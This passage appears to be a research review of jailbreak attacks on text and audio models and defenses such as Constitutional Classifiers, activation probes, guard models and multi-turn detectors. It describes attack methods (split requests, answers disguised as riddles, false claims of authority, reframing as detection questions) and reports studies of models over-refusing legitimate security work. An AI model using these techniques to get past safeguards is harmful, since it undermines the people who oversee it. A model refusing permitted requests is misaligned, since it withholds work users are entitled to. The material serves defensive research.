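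The signal attacks did not hide the request. In a check of 160 altered recordings, a speech recognizer got only 1.9% of the words wrong on average. The models could presumably understand most of the recordings too, so an instruction about what to refuse still applied.

Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, found something similar inside six audio models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones that had succeeded. The classifiers separated the two increasingly well in the middle and later layers, but the models' probability of starting a refusal stayed near zero. They call this mismatch the risk-to-refusal gap.

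The finding suggests that the models detect the risk but fail to act on it. However, the harmless examples were ordinary synthetic speech, while the harmful ones came from jailbreak collections, so the classifiers could have partly learned to detect signs of an attack instead of harm.

Their defense, AEGIS, uses a small classifier in a middle layer to switch on extra trained weights in later layers, which push the model toward refusing. Across the six models and three collections of attacks, it cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%. When the team left the tested collection out of the training data, the rate was 2.6%. They did not test attacks adapted to the defense.

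They also tried a different defensive prompt, and a defense that transcribes the audio first. These are the rates of unsafe answers from Qwen2-Audio:

| Defense | AJailBench | JALMBench | Dialogues | Change in harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7% | 27.0% | 33.9% | +12.0 points |
| Transcription first | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 points |
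| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | +5.3 points |

The defensive prompt helped much less here than in the experiment by Feng and colleagues, and the rate of unsafe answers rose on JALMBench. A system prompt instruction is therefore not a reliable defense against spoken attacks. Its effect seems to depend on the wording, the model and the attack.

Transcription is the closest equivalent to canonicalization for speech, because it reduces every delivery of a sentence to the same text. It worked very well on dialogues between several speakers. It made almost no difference on AJailBench, which is mostly text jailbreaks read aloud, as expected when the attack is in the words. The rise on JALMBench is harder to explain. Perhaps Qwen2-Audio could process some requests as text that it had failed to process as audio.

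These results weaken the idea that each attack needs a defense at its own level. A defender can tell from an attack's level which change to the input would undo it. But strengthening the model's tendency to refuse can also work, as long as the model still understands the request.

### Cleaning the recording

Purification is meant to remove an attack from the sound before the model processes it. It should work best on optimized noise, which, like an optimized suffix in text, depends on a precise pattern.

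In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio with noise of this kind and succeeded on about 79% of harmful requests. Random noise never succeeded. An ordinary noise-removal program raised the share of attacks that failed from 20.5% to 99.2%. Their scoring could count a meaningless answer as safe, so 99.2% may be somewhat too high.

Purification also affects harmless recordings. The next table shows transcription errors on clear speech and a rating, from 1 to 10, of the model's answers in conversations about audio.

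| Treatment of every recording | Words wrong | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 6.77 |
| Noise removal | 3.4% | 6.28 |
| Weak added noise | 7.3% | 5.96 |
| Strong added noise | 27.9% | 5.25 |
| Activation patching | 3.2% | 6.80 |

Adding noise can break up the attacker's pattern, much as SmoothLLM's typos break a suffix, but it did the most damage to ordinary use. The team's own method, activation patching, runs the model on a cleaned copy of the recording and uses the resulting activations to replace the 5% that are most sensitive to noise. This preserved answer quality but tripled the computation. To measure protection, the team used the original clean recordings for the replacement, which a real defender would not have.

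Compression can also destroy an optimized pattern. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that encoding and decoding the sound with a neural network stopped almost every attack tested. It also warns that attackers who know about such a defense can adapt to it.

Purification did much worse against an attack on the embedding layer. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) tested recordings altered to change the speech tokens, the units into which some models convert sound. After noise removal, the speech recognizer Whisper had a word error rate of 97%, compared with mostly 7% to 16% for two other attacks. The best defense, which purifies the sound with a diffusion model, reduced the 97% to 22%. The test measured transcription errors, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, but it suggests that removing audible noise may not restore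 the model's interpretation of the words.

No purification method should help much against narrative framing, since a perfectly clean recording still contains the story.

### Guards that listen to the whole recording

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present SALMONN-Guard in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*. It examines speech, background sounds and any written question together. They trained it on about 1,800 harmless examples and 8,500 harmful ones, which covered three types of attack. In the first, harmful speech overlaps with harmless speech. In the second, harmless speech plays over harmful background sounds. In the third, several speakers discuss something harmful, and an innocent-looking written question refers to their conversation.

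| Attack | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SALMONN-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping speech | 99.8% | 37.3% | 12.9% |
| Harmful background sounds | 100% | 88.6% | 5.2% |
| Dialogue with a written question | 87.0% | 63.9% | 14.1% |
| Speech insertion (not in training) | 23.2% | 13.4% | 0% |
| Speech editing (not in training) | 33.0% | 23.0% | 3.0% |

The table shows attack success rates. For overlapping speech and background sounds, an attack succeeds when a model wrongly approves a recording, for example as suitable for a young child. These rows measure how well a model recognizes harmful audio, and a wrong answer is not a jailbreak in the usual sense. The dialogue row measures how often a model gives harmful answers.

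SALMONN-Guard had no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings. But those recordings were a control for the approval questions, so the result doesn't show how often the guard would block a harmless dialogue. The results in the last two rows are encouraging because the guard had not trained on those attacks, although the attacks were also much easier for the undefended models to resist.

Some of these attacks may not need a guard that processes audio. Liao and colleagues tested dialogues from the same collection, and transcription was enough to stop most of them. Transcription can't help with background sounds that contain no words.

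*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) therefore uses two detectors. One detects dangerous sounds and features of the voice, such as whether it belongs to a child. The other transcribes the speech and classifies the text. Rules then combine their results, so a system can block a combination of voice and content even if it would allow each separately.

On the team's own speech test, AudioGuard labeled both the sound and the content correctly 83% of the time, compared with 36% for Gemini 3. That test closely matches the categories AudioGuard was built to detect. On two outside collections of audio jailbreaks, AudioGuard was 89% and 95% accurate, only three or four points ahead of the best general model.

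The text detector also outperformed its base model in all 17 languages tested, although its safety training was only in English. VoiceSHIELD's probable weakness in other languages may therefore be avoidable, at least for a guard that works from a transcript.

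## Which levels can classifiers read?

An output classifier is a guard model that labels answers, so it can ignore the linguistic level of an attack. A useful answer has to reveal who the murderer is, whether the reader asks for the novel's ending in a cipher, in an unfinished sentence or in the role of the editor.

An output classifier works only if the answer is in plain language and would be harmful whoever received it. Attackers can ask for a disguised answer too, as they do in many cipher attacks. A summary of the last chapter is the same text whether it goes to the real editor or an impostor, so the classifier can't help a publisher serve one and refuse the other. The second problem mostly disappears for content that almost nobody should receive, such as detailed help with chemical weapons.

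Developers can choose between three designs:

| Classifier | What it reads | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Input-only | The prompt | Disguises it can't decode, and requests in scattered pieces |
| Output-only | The answer | Answers that make sense only next to the prompt |
| Exchange | The answer together with the prompt | Disguises it can't follow even with both sides in view |

### Anthropic's first version

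Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025), put an input classifier in front of the assistant and an output classifier behind it. The output classifier dealt with many well-known attacks, including optimized suffixes and long series of invented examples. The team trained the input classifier partly to protect the output classifier, by blocking attempts to set up a code and requests for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt.

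The name comes from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what to allow and block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The team then translated and paraphrased these examples and wrapped them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. The training data therefore contained the same content at several linguistic levels with the same label, which should teach the classifiers to ignore the form. Another model generated more attacks, some spanning several turns.

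After each token the assistant writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The system can't take back what the user has already seen, so detecting harm late is much less useful than detecting it early.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on the great majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to build a weapon would need many correct answers. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) on ten questions. No one got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. One attack seemed to succeed, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens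 after the output classifier flagged a response.

The prototype had the most impressive human testing, but it refused many harmless requests. A later version with smaller classifiers increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, that version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds excluded from its training, compared with 14% for the same assistant without classifiers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

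### Split requests and disguised answers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) described two weaknesses found in further testing. One was to reconstruction attacks, in which the attacker scatters pieces of a request through a longer text and the assistant puts them together. The input classifier doesn't flag the pieces because each one looks harmless. This is close to a discourse attack, since the meaning is harmful only when the pieces are combined.

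The other weakness is output obfuscation, in which the assistant answers in substitute words, metaphors or riddles. If the assistant used a flower's name for each suspect, the output classifier would receive only a harmless remark about a tulip, but someone who had also seen the question could work out who the murderer was.

Disguises like these make the answers an attacker gets less accurate. The team tested two attacks that combined split requests with disguised answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. So a classifier can make a jailbreak less useful even when it fails to block it. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less, and stronger models may be better at answering accurately in disguised form.

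### Reading both sides of the conversation

An exchange classifier first judges the prompt alone, then keeps checking the answer against the prompt as the assistant writes. Split requests often become easier to recognize once the assistant starts to assemble the pieces in its answer. The team didn't need a special training method for this and just gave their input classifier the answer as well.

Paid testers then attacked a series of systems. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

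| System | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

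The exchange classifier halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. Two were found in 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the old rate. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

Pooling the last three rows gives stronger evidence, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000. A gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Even this overstates the evidence, because it treats every query as independent, whereas an attacker will often submit many variations on one idea. The assistant under attack, the rewards and half of the questions also changed during the testing.

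Attackers also needed more time to defeat the exchange classifier. Four attacks got the old system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the third system. Experts outside the program did, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. The program's failure to find one may therefore be partly due to who took part.

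The table also casts doubt on the paper's comparison of the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 version's 0.38%. The team's rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the new architecture. Since few users ask about anything near the forbidden topics, a low refusal rate across all traffic could also hide a much higher one for chemistry students.

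### Probes that use the model's own activations

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. The team first cut the cost by having a smaller classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a stronger one. Many false alarms from the smaller classifier are acceptable because each leads only to a second check.

They then replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. As the assistant processes each token, its layers produce activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it has worked out so far. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

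p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The assistant has already computed a, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

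Training a probe to work during an answer is hard because each training label covers a whole exchange, and an answer that turns harmful in its third paragraph may begin with two harmless ones. The team gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe wasn't penalized for calling a harmless opening harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't set off an alarm.

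On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It beat the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger one, which the team built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. These attacks were fixed, so the live testing is better evidence.

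In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. Its refusal rate was 0.05% in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in over 1,700 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to discover. The system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

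Probes may have an advantage at the lower linguistic levels. Character changes have defeated published guard models, which have to interpret the text themselves. A probe instead reads the assistant's activations, which may already contain the meaning of a disguised word if the assistant has decoded it. But typos noticeably weakened the probe that David, Fomin and LeVi tested, so probes aren't immune to surface changes.

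### Classifiers in use in 2026

Anthropic's more recent figures come from products, and most are about false alarms. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives another reason for blocking some harmless requests on purpose, which is that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only this "safety margin" of harmless requests. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure is for a technique Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one.

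The biology classifier was much too broad at first but became more precise. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. The system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Most of the gain was on everyday medical and educational questions, and the system still diverts professional research in fields such as virology and toxicology.

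For the next model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards in an average coding session. Part of this drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, so not all of it reflects a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic and outside testers found no jailbreak of critical severity, though less serious ones may exist.

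In professional biology, the text of a request is sometimes not enough to distinguish an honest researcher from an attacker. Making a live vaccine requires growing the same pathogen the vaccine protects against, so both could send the same request and want the same answer. The difference is pragmatic, and no classifier can find it in identical text. Anthropic therefore verifies professionals separately and gives them access to a version with fewer restrictions. A publisher could likewise give its editor a login instead of relying on a classifier to judge her story.

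### A theoretical limit on weaker filters

Developers want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can't always work on prompts, however well designed.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which lets anyone lock a message quickly but takes a certain amount of computation to open. Suppose a program writes harmless prompts, choosing each word partly at random. An attacker can replace the random numbers behind those choices with a locked message, and the prompt still looks like any other harmless prompt. The model recovers the numbers from the words, opens the lock, and follows the instruction inside. A filter with much less time can't open the lock, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.

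The theorem depends on four main assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter can't use the model's internals. Its designers may send the model test prompts, but the filter has no full access to the weights when it is in use.
- The model is one that finds and obeys hidden messages of this kind.

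The last assumption is the furthest from practice. The theorem shows that some models have no efficient prompt filter, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that cryptographic weaknesses that look artificial have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. This history is a reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence that current assistants have the weakness.

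A more ordinary version of this problem arises when a guard can't decode a cipher that its assistant can. A developer can train the guard on that cipher, but no amount of training would help against the construction in the proof.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters that holds even when the filter runs longer than the model. It concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognize, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to recognize. A plain statement of the novel's ending is easy to recognize, so the theorem does not weaken the main argument for output classifiers.

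Anthropic's final system also falls partly outside the assumptions of the theorem about prompt filters. The probe uses the model's internals, and the exchange classifier reads the answer, which the model writes after interpreting the prompt. This doesn't prove that the system is safe, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Another option is to have the model assess its own conversations, so that the filter is exactly as capable as the model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking Claude to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had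 flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

That rate is about 20 times the share of traffic that the production classifiers flagged, which would be far too high for automatic refusals. It is easier to accept for a system that helps choose conversations for review. Zhang and colleagues say that since June the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. However, the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it leaves out any attack that fooled both. Self-assessment may also have a weakness at the pragmatic level, because a story that persuaded Claude to help might persuade it that helping was fine.

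### Separating the goal from the framing

The classifiers so far give one score for everything they read. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, tried to separate what a prompt asks for, its goal, from how it presents the request, its framing. They describe the model's decision with a simple formula. The model complies if

ω(F) · (r − b) > U,

where r stands for the rewards of doing the task, b for the penalties, U for a threshold, and ω(F) for the weight that the framing F gives to each consideration. When the reader claims to be the editor, the task and its consequences stay the same, but being helpful counts for more and keeping the secret counts for less. The formula is a way of thinking about framing, not something that the team measured inside a model.

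Separating goal from framing required prompts that differed in only one of the two. GPT-4.1 rewrote harmful and harmless prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other fixed. With the bare requests added, this gave 6,269 prompts. A small network then learned to turn a model's activations into two lists of numbers. Training made the first lists similar for prompts with the same goal, and the second lists similar for prompts with the same framing. It also discouraged overlap between the two lists and required that together they could reconstruct the original activations.

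The separation was only partial. On Llama 3, the goal explained 37% of the variation in the goal list and the framing explained 18%. In the framing list, the framing explained 22% and the goal explained 18%. The team wanted to keep some overlap because not every framing makes sense with every goal, but this means that a detector using the framing list also uses some information about the goal.

Their detector, FrameShield, learns the usual range of framings from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt that is more unusual than 95% of them. It should therefore flag about 5% of similar harmless prompts. Across eight small open models, the version that picks the most informative layer was 74% to 94% accurate. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations, was 59% to 75% accurate on the same prompts.

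A second test, on the jailbreaks the team had started from, gave less consistent results. A simpler version of FrameShield had higher accuracy than JBShield on three of four models. But its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, tied JBShield's on one model and was lower on the other three, with 0.64 against 0.88 on Mistral. The comparison with other detectors may also be unfair. Llama Guard's scores look like those from a test with only harmful prompts, while FrameShield's do not, so the two may have been tested on different mixes of prompts.

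Even a perfect version of this method would detect unusual framing, not harm. It would miss a blunt request for something dangerous, which has no story to flag, and it could confuse the real editor with the impostor, since both may explain themselves in much the same way. The method is more promising as one signal among several, because a system could examine the goal more closely when the framing is odd.

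### Giving a detector a list of techniques

A general-purpose model may also detect attacks better if it is told which tricks to look for. Giarrusso and colleagues tested this on their students' conversations with the Italian model Minerva, including 185 successful attacks. Role-play or fiction appeared in 105 of those attacks and encoding or obfuscation in only 13, so a detector for them mostly has to recognize framing.

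The team took 91 successful attacks, leaving out those aimed at the system's own instructions, and showed GPT-5 only the user's messages. GPT-5 had to name the jailbreak technique or answer "benign". It recognized 60 of the 91 attacks (65.9%) without help and 71 (78.0%) when the prompt included the team's taxonomy. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attacks it had missed and missed two it had caught, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.007).

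The test had no harmless conversations, so it can't show whether GPT-5 became better at recognizing jailbreaks or just more inclined to suspect them. A long list of suspicious techniques could easily make it more suspicious. The largest gain, 29.4 percentage points, was on attempts to make Minerva state falsehoods. Many people wouldn't call those jailbreaks, so the taxonomy may have helped partly by defining what the team counted as one. A better test would add harmless stories and role-play, which use many of the same techniques.

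## What works against persuasion, false framing and multi-turn attacks?

A reader who falsely claims to be the novel's editor is making a pragmatic attack. She lies about who she is and why she is asking, but hides nothing in the wording of her request.

### What a sentence does

A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as requesting, promising, warning or ordering. In an indirect speech act, the literal wording doesn't match the act. For example, "Can you tell me how the book ends?" is literally a question about ability, but people use it as a request.

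An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. If a user writes, "The back cover goes to the printer at noon," she implies that she works for the publisher and needs an answer quickly. She has stated neither, so a filter for false claims about employment would find none.

Words can also appear without serving their usual function. "Reveal the ending" is an order if the reader says it to the assistant, but not if she pastes in an email containing it and asks for a translation.

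Claims of authority also raise the question of whether the speaker is entitled to what she asks for. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes which source is entitled to direct an action from which parts of the context change a model's behavior. A false claim to be the editor works when it changes the model's behavior without creating any entitlement. A model that ignored all such claims would be safe from this trick, but it would also refuse the real editor's requests.

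### The same words from two people

The assistant has to estimate how likely it is that a request is legitimate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, separates what the assistant knew beforehand from what the text adds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | legitimate sender) / P(text | attacker).

Suppose there is one real editor for every 99 other readers who want the ending. If every editor mentions her job and 10% of the others falsely claim it, the claim multiplies the odds that the person making it is an editor by ten, which raises the chance from 1% to about 9%. If all the others start making the claim, the chance drops back to 1%. Reading the messages more carefully can't raise it, because both groups now send the same text. But a login that every editor has, and that only one impostor in 10,000 can get, would raise the chance to 99%.

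This problem is common in cybersecurity, because people who defend a network have to discuss the same attacks as people who break into one. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests that students made to three models from 2024 while defending computer systems in a competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, under a definition that counted vague answers as refusals. The rate was 30.5% for requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest.

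The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. When they reworded the refused requests to leave the claim out, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they retried only refused requests, so some of the fall could come from asking again. Students may also have mentioned their authorization mainly when a task was sensitive.

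The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that had both a suspicious word and a claim of authorization. The published rates imply only about ten such requests. The study is better evidence that honest claims of authority failed to help than that they did harm.

### Persuasion

Giarrusso and colleagues base their categories of persuasion on an earlier list of 40 techniques from social science. They include logical argument, real or invented authority, emotional appeals, urgency and coercion. Apart from coercion, these are also ordinary ways to explain a request, so a detector that flags persuasion would often flag the real editor too.

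Different kinds of persuasion work on different models. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tested several open models in Indian languages, found that appeals to authority, misrepresentation and logical appeals worked much better than some other styles. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that four models differed in which kinds worked on them. A defense trained on the techniques that work on one model may therefore miss some that work on another.

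*IndicSafeEval* also reports that persuasion worked better in English and Hindi, where the models were more fluent. Low attack success rates in some other languages often reflected the models' poor language skills rather than better safety training. If so, a model could become easier to persuade in a language as it becomes more fluent. Fluency can help against disguised spelling, because a safety-trained model that can read the disguise has a better chance of recognizing the harmful request.

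Summarizing a message first removes some of the persuasion, as Zeng and colleagues found, but it removes honest explanations along with false ones.

### The Four-Checkpoint study

In February 2026, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju published a large test of framing on commercial models. They describe a model's safeguards as four checkpoints, with a literal check and an intent check on both the input and the output. The literal check looks for harmful words or patterns, and the intent check considers purpose and consequences.

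They wrote 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint:

- Input-literal: three techniques that disguise the request with odd spelling, split it into pieces or use euphemisms.
- Input-intent: four that give a respectable reason, such as research, prevention, fiction or police training.
- Output-literal: three that ask for the answer in an abstract format and in mild language.
- Output-intent: three that turn the question around, so that the user asks how to detect or investigate something.

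For the novel, an attacker using an output-intent technique might ask how an attentive reader could identify the murderer from the clues. A good answer would reveal the ending, although it would look like a lesson in close reading.

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju applied the techniques to 81 harmful requests and sent them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the plain requests, this gave 3,312 tests. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded each answer from 0 to 3. A complete refusal scored 0, a refusal that let some details slip scored 1, an answer with most of the information scored 2, and full compliance scored 3. The weighted attack success rate is the average grade as a share of the maximum:

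WASR = (1/n) Σ (gradeᵢ / 3).

Four answers graded 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a weighted rate of 50%. Their ordinary rate, which counts only full compliance, is 25%. Over the whole study, the weighted rate was 52.7%, well above the ordinary rate of 22.6%, because about 42% of answers were graded 2.

| Checkpoint targeted | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mean weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
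| None (plain request) | 7% (2%) | 7% (2%) | 21% (11%) | 12% |
| Input-literal | 10% (3%) | 8% (3%) | 22% (12%) | 13% |
| Input-intent | 62% (7%) | 45% (3%) | 72% (33%) | 60% |
| Output-literal | 87% (61%) | 51% (24%) | 78% (34%) | 72% |
| Output-intent | 82% (47%) | 80% (39%) | 78% (33%) | 79% |

The figures in parentheses are rates of full compliance. Odd spelling and split requests were slightly less effective than plain requests on all three models, and Claude sometimes pointed out the trick as it refused. Giving a respectable reason was far more effective on the weighted measure, but it rarely produced full compliance on GPT-5 and Claude, so most of the increase there came from partial answers.

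### What the checkpoints can't show

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that output-stage defenses are the weakest. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they tested the models from outside and inferred the checkpoints from the results. They acknowledge that the checkpoints are an abstraction and that safety training affects every stage at once. The models may not have had a separate output check of the kind they describe.

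The output-stage prompts also included a respectable reason, so their higher success rate could come from combining two kinds of attack. A direct test, which the study leaves to future work, would give the finished answers to an output classifier and count how many it catches.

Another problem is that the 79% probably includes a good deal of defensive information that the models were right to give. A bank that explains to customers how to recognize fraud has to describe how fraud works, and a similar explanation from a model may be a good answer to someone who asks how to detect fraud. The study had no comparison set of honest questions about detection, and the judge received only the category of harm, without the original request. In one example, the judge gave the top grade to an outline of signs of a misinformation campaign, partly because someone could reverse-engineer it.

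The stability check was also lenient. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju repeated about a tenth of the tests ten times and call 91.9% of the results stable, but they allow a difference of one grade, a third of the scale. Only 48.9% received the same grade every time. Newer models have replaced all three they tested, so the exact rates are out of date.

The most convincing result is that, at least for these models, false but respectable reasons were a much bigger problem (60%) than disguised wording (13%). The gap is too large for random variation to explain, and it doesn't depend on any theory about output checks.

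### How well judges handle these cases

The weighted rate requires a judge that can distinguish partial answers from full ones. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju compared two Claude models as judges, and the models agreed on 76.6% of 150 answers. The smaller model often misjudged answers that included educational disclaimers. The researchers chose the larger model, which matched manual labels on 91% of 100 answers, although this meant it also graded its own answers.

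Reynolds tested judges on pragmatic cases, such as quoted orders, claimed authority and indirect requests. The material was harmless, and a typical order was to print the name of a color. Three small models each answered 18 prompts, for a total of 54 answers. Reynolds labeled all the answers, and one of the three models also graded them.

The judge and the author agreed with a kappa of 0.14 on whether an answer posed a risk and 0.79 on whether the model had refused. Even the 0.79 is unreliable, because there were only two refusals. The judge identified three of the seven answers that broke the rules and none of the 11 partial successes.

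Reynolds then added two judges that had not written any of the answers, and ran all three with and without a description of the expected behavior. The best judge caught six of the seven rule-breaking answers when given the description and three without it. No judge recognized more than two of the 11 partial successes either way.

This pilot used small judge models and one person's labels, so it doesn't show how often people would disagree or how well a leading model would judge. Reynolds also warns that 18 prompts are too few to measure agreement precisely. But the failure on partial successes matters for the Four-Checkpoint study, where partial answers account for the whole difference between 22.6% and 52.7%.

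In one of the answers, a model refused to disclose a protected string but repeated it while explaining its refusal, so a single label may not be enough. Similarly, if the publisher's assistant wrote, "I can't tell you that the gardener did it," it would both refuse the request and leak the ending.

### Guards and detectors against multi-turn attacks

A conversation gives an attacker more room to build a false situation and learn from each reply. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models can be much more vulnerable over several turns on topics where they look safe in single-message tests.

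Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest comparison of defenses in *D-Judge*. They ran five multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using 159 harmful requests. The last two columns give the average attack success rate and the lowest and highest rates among the five attacks.

| Defense | Type | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.3% | 24.1–81.8% |
| SmoothLLM | Input preprocessing | 55.2% | 21.5–73.6% |
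| Paraphrasing | Input preprocessing | 54.6% | 19.5–79.9% |
| Temporal Context Awareness | History-aware detector | 54.2% | 19.5–76.1% |
| Neural Barrier Function | History-aware detector | 50.2% | 17.7–75.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Single-turn guard | 48.1% | 17.0–71.1% |
| Aligner | Output rewriting | 47.3% | 14.6–68.6% |
| WildGuard | Single-turn guard | 46.1% | 13.2–63.5% |
| Backtranslation | Input preprocessing | 44.6% | 17.7–61.2% |
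| ProAct | Output rewriting | 42.4% | 18.5–72.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Single-turn guard | 40.4% | 15.1–58.0% |
| D-Judge | Output rewriting | 8.6% | 2.5–17.0% |

Adding typos to prompts or paraphrasing them made little difference, as in most tests on single fluent messages. Backtranslation did better. It infers a plain request that would have produced the assistant's draft answer, then checks whether the model refuses that request. This removes some of the framing, which may explain the advantage.

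Two history-aware detectors, Temporal Context Awareness and Neural Barrier Function, did worse than all three guards that judge each message separately, even though tracking the history should have given them an advantage. Temporal Context Awareness adds up risk from turn to turn. Neural Barrier Function treats the conversation as a system that moves between states and tries to keep it out of unsafe ones. The audited conversation monitor, which also kept a running total, had similar trouble.

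A likely reason is that memory of earlier turns helps little if each turn looked harmless. A single-turn guard may still catch the final answer, which usually contains the harmful content in plain words.

The comparison doesn't prove that conversation history is useless. Gong and colleagues ran each defense at its original settings instead of matching their rates of refusing benign requests, so a detector with a lower alarm threshold might have stopped more attacks. They also didn't test an exchange classifier like Anthropic's.

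Chen and colleagues had a similarly poor result with a guard on a newer model, GLM-4.7. The guard blocked six prompts and lowered the attack success rate from 70.0% to 67.5%, or by about two requests out of 80. They recommend that defenses track whether harmless-looking requests are adding up to a forbidden goal, and how specific the requests become after a refusal.

### Misleading the attacker's judge

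D-Judge differs in principle from the other defenses in the table, except perhaps ProAct, which tries to make an automated attack stop early. Many automated attacks use a second language model to score how close each answer is to the harmful goal. The attacking program revises its question until the score beats the previous best, then moves on to the next turn. It stops when an answer gets the maximum score.

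D-Judge rewrites the assistant's answers before they leave the system so that they sound more harmful without containing more information. For example, the assistant might say that several suspects remain in chapter ten. If the attacker's judge rates the rewritten answer as close to revealing the ending, the attacker's program continues from a useless answer or stops.

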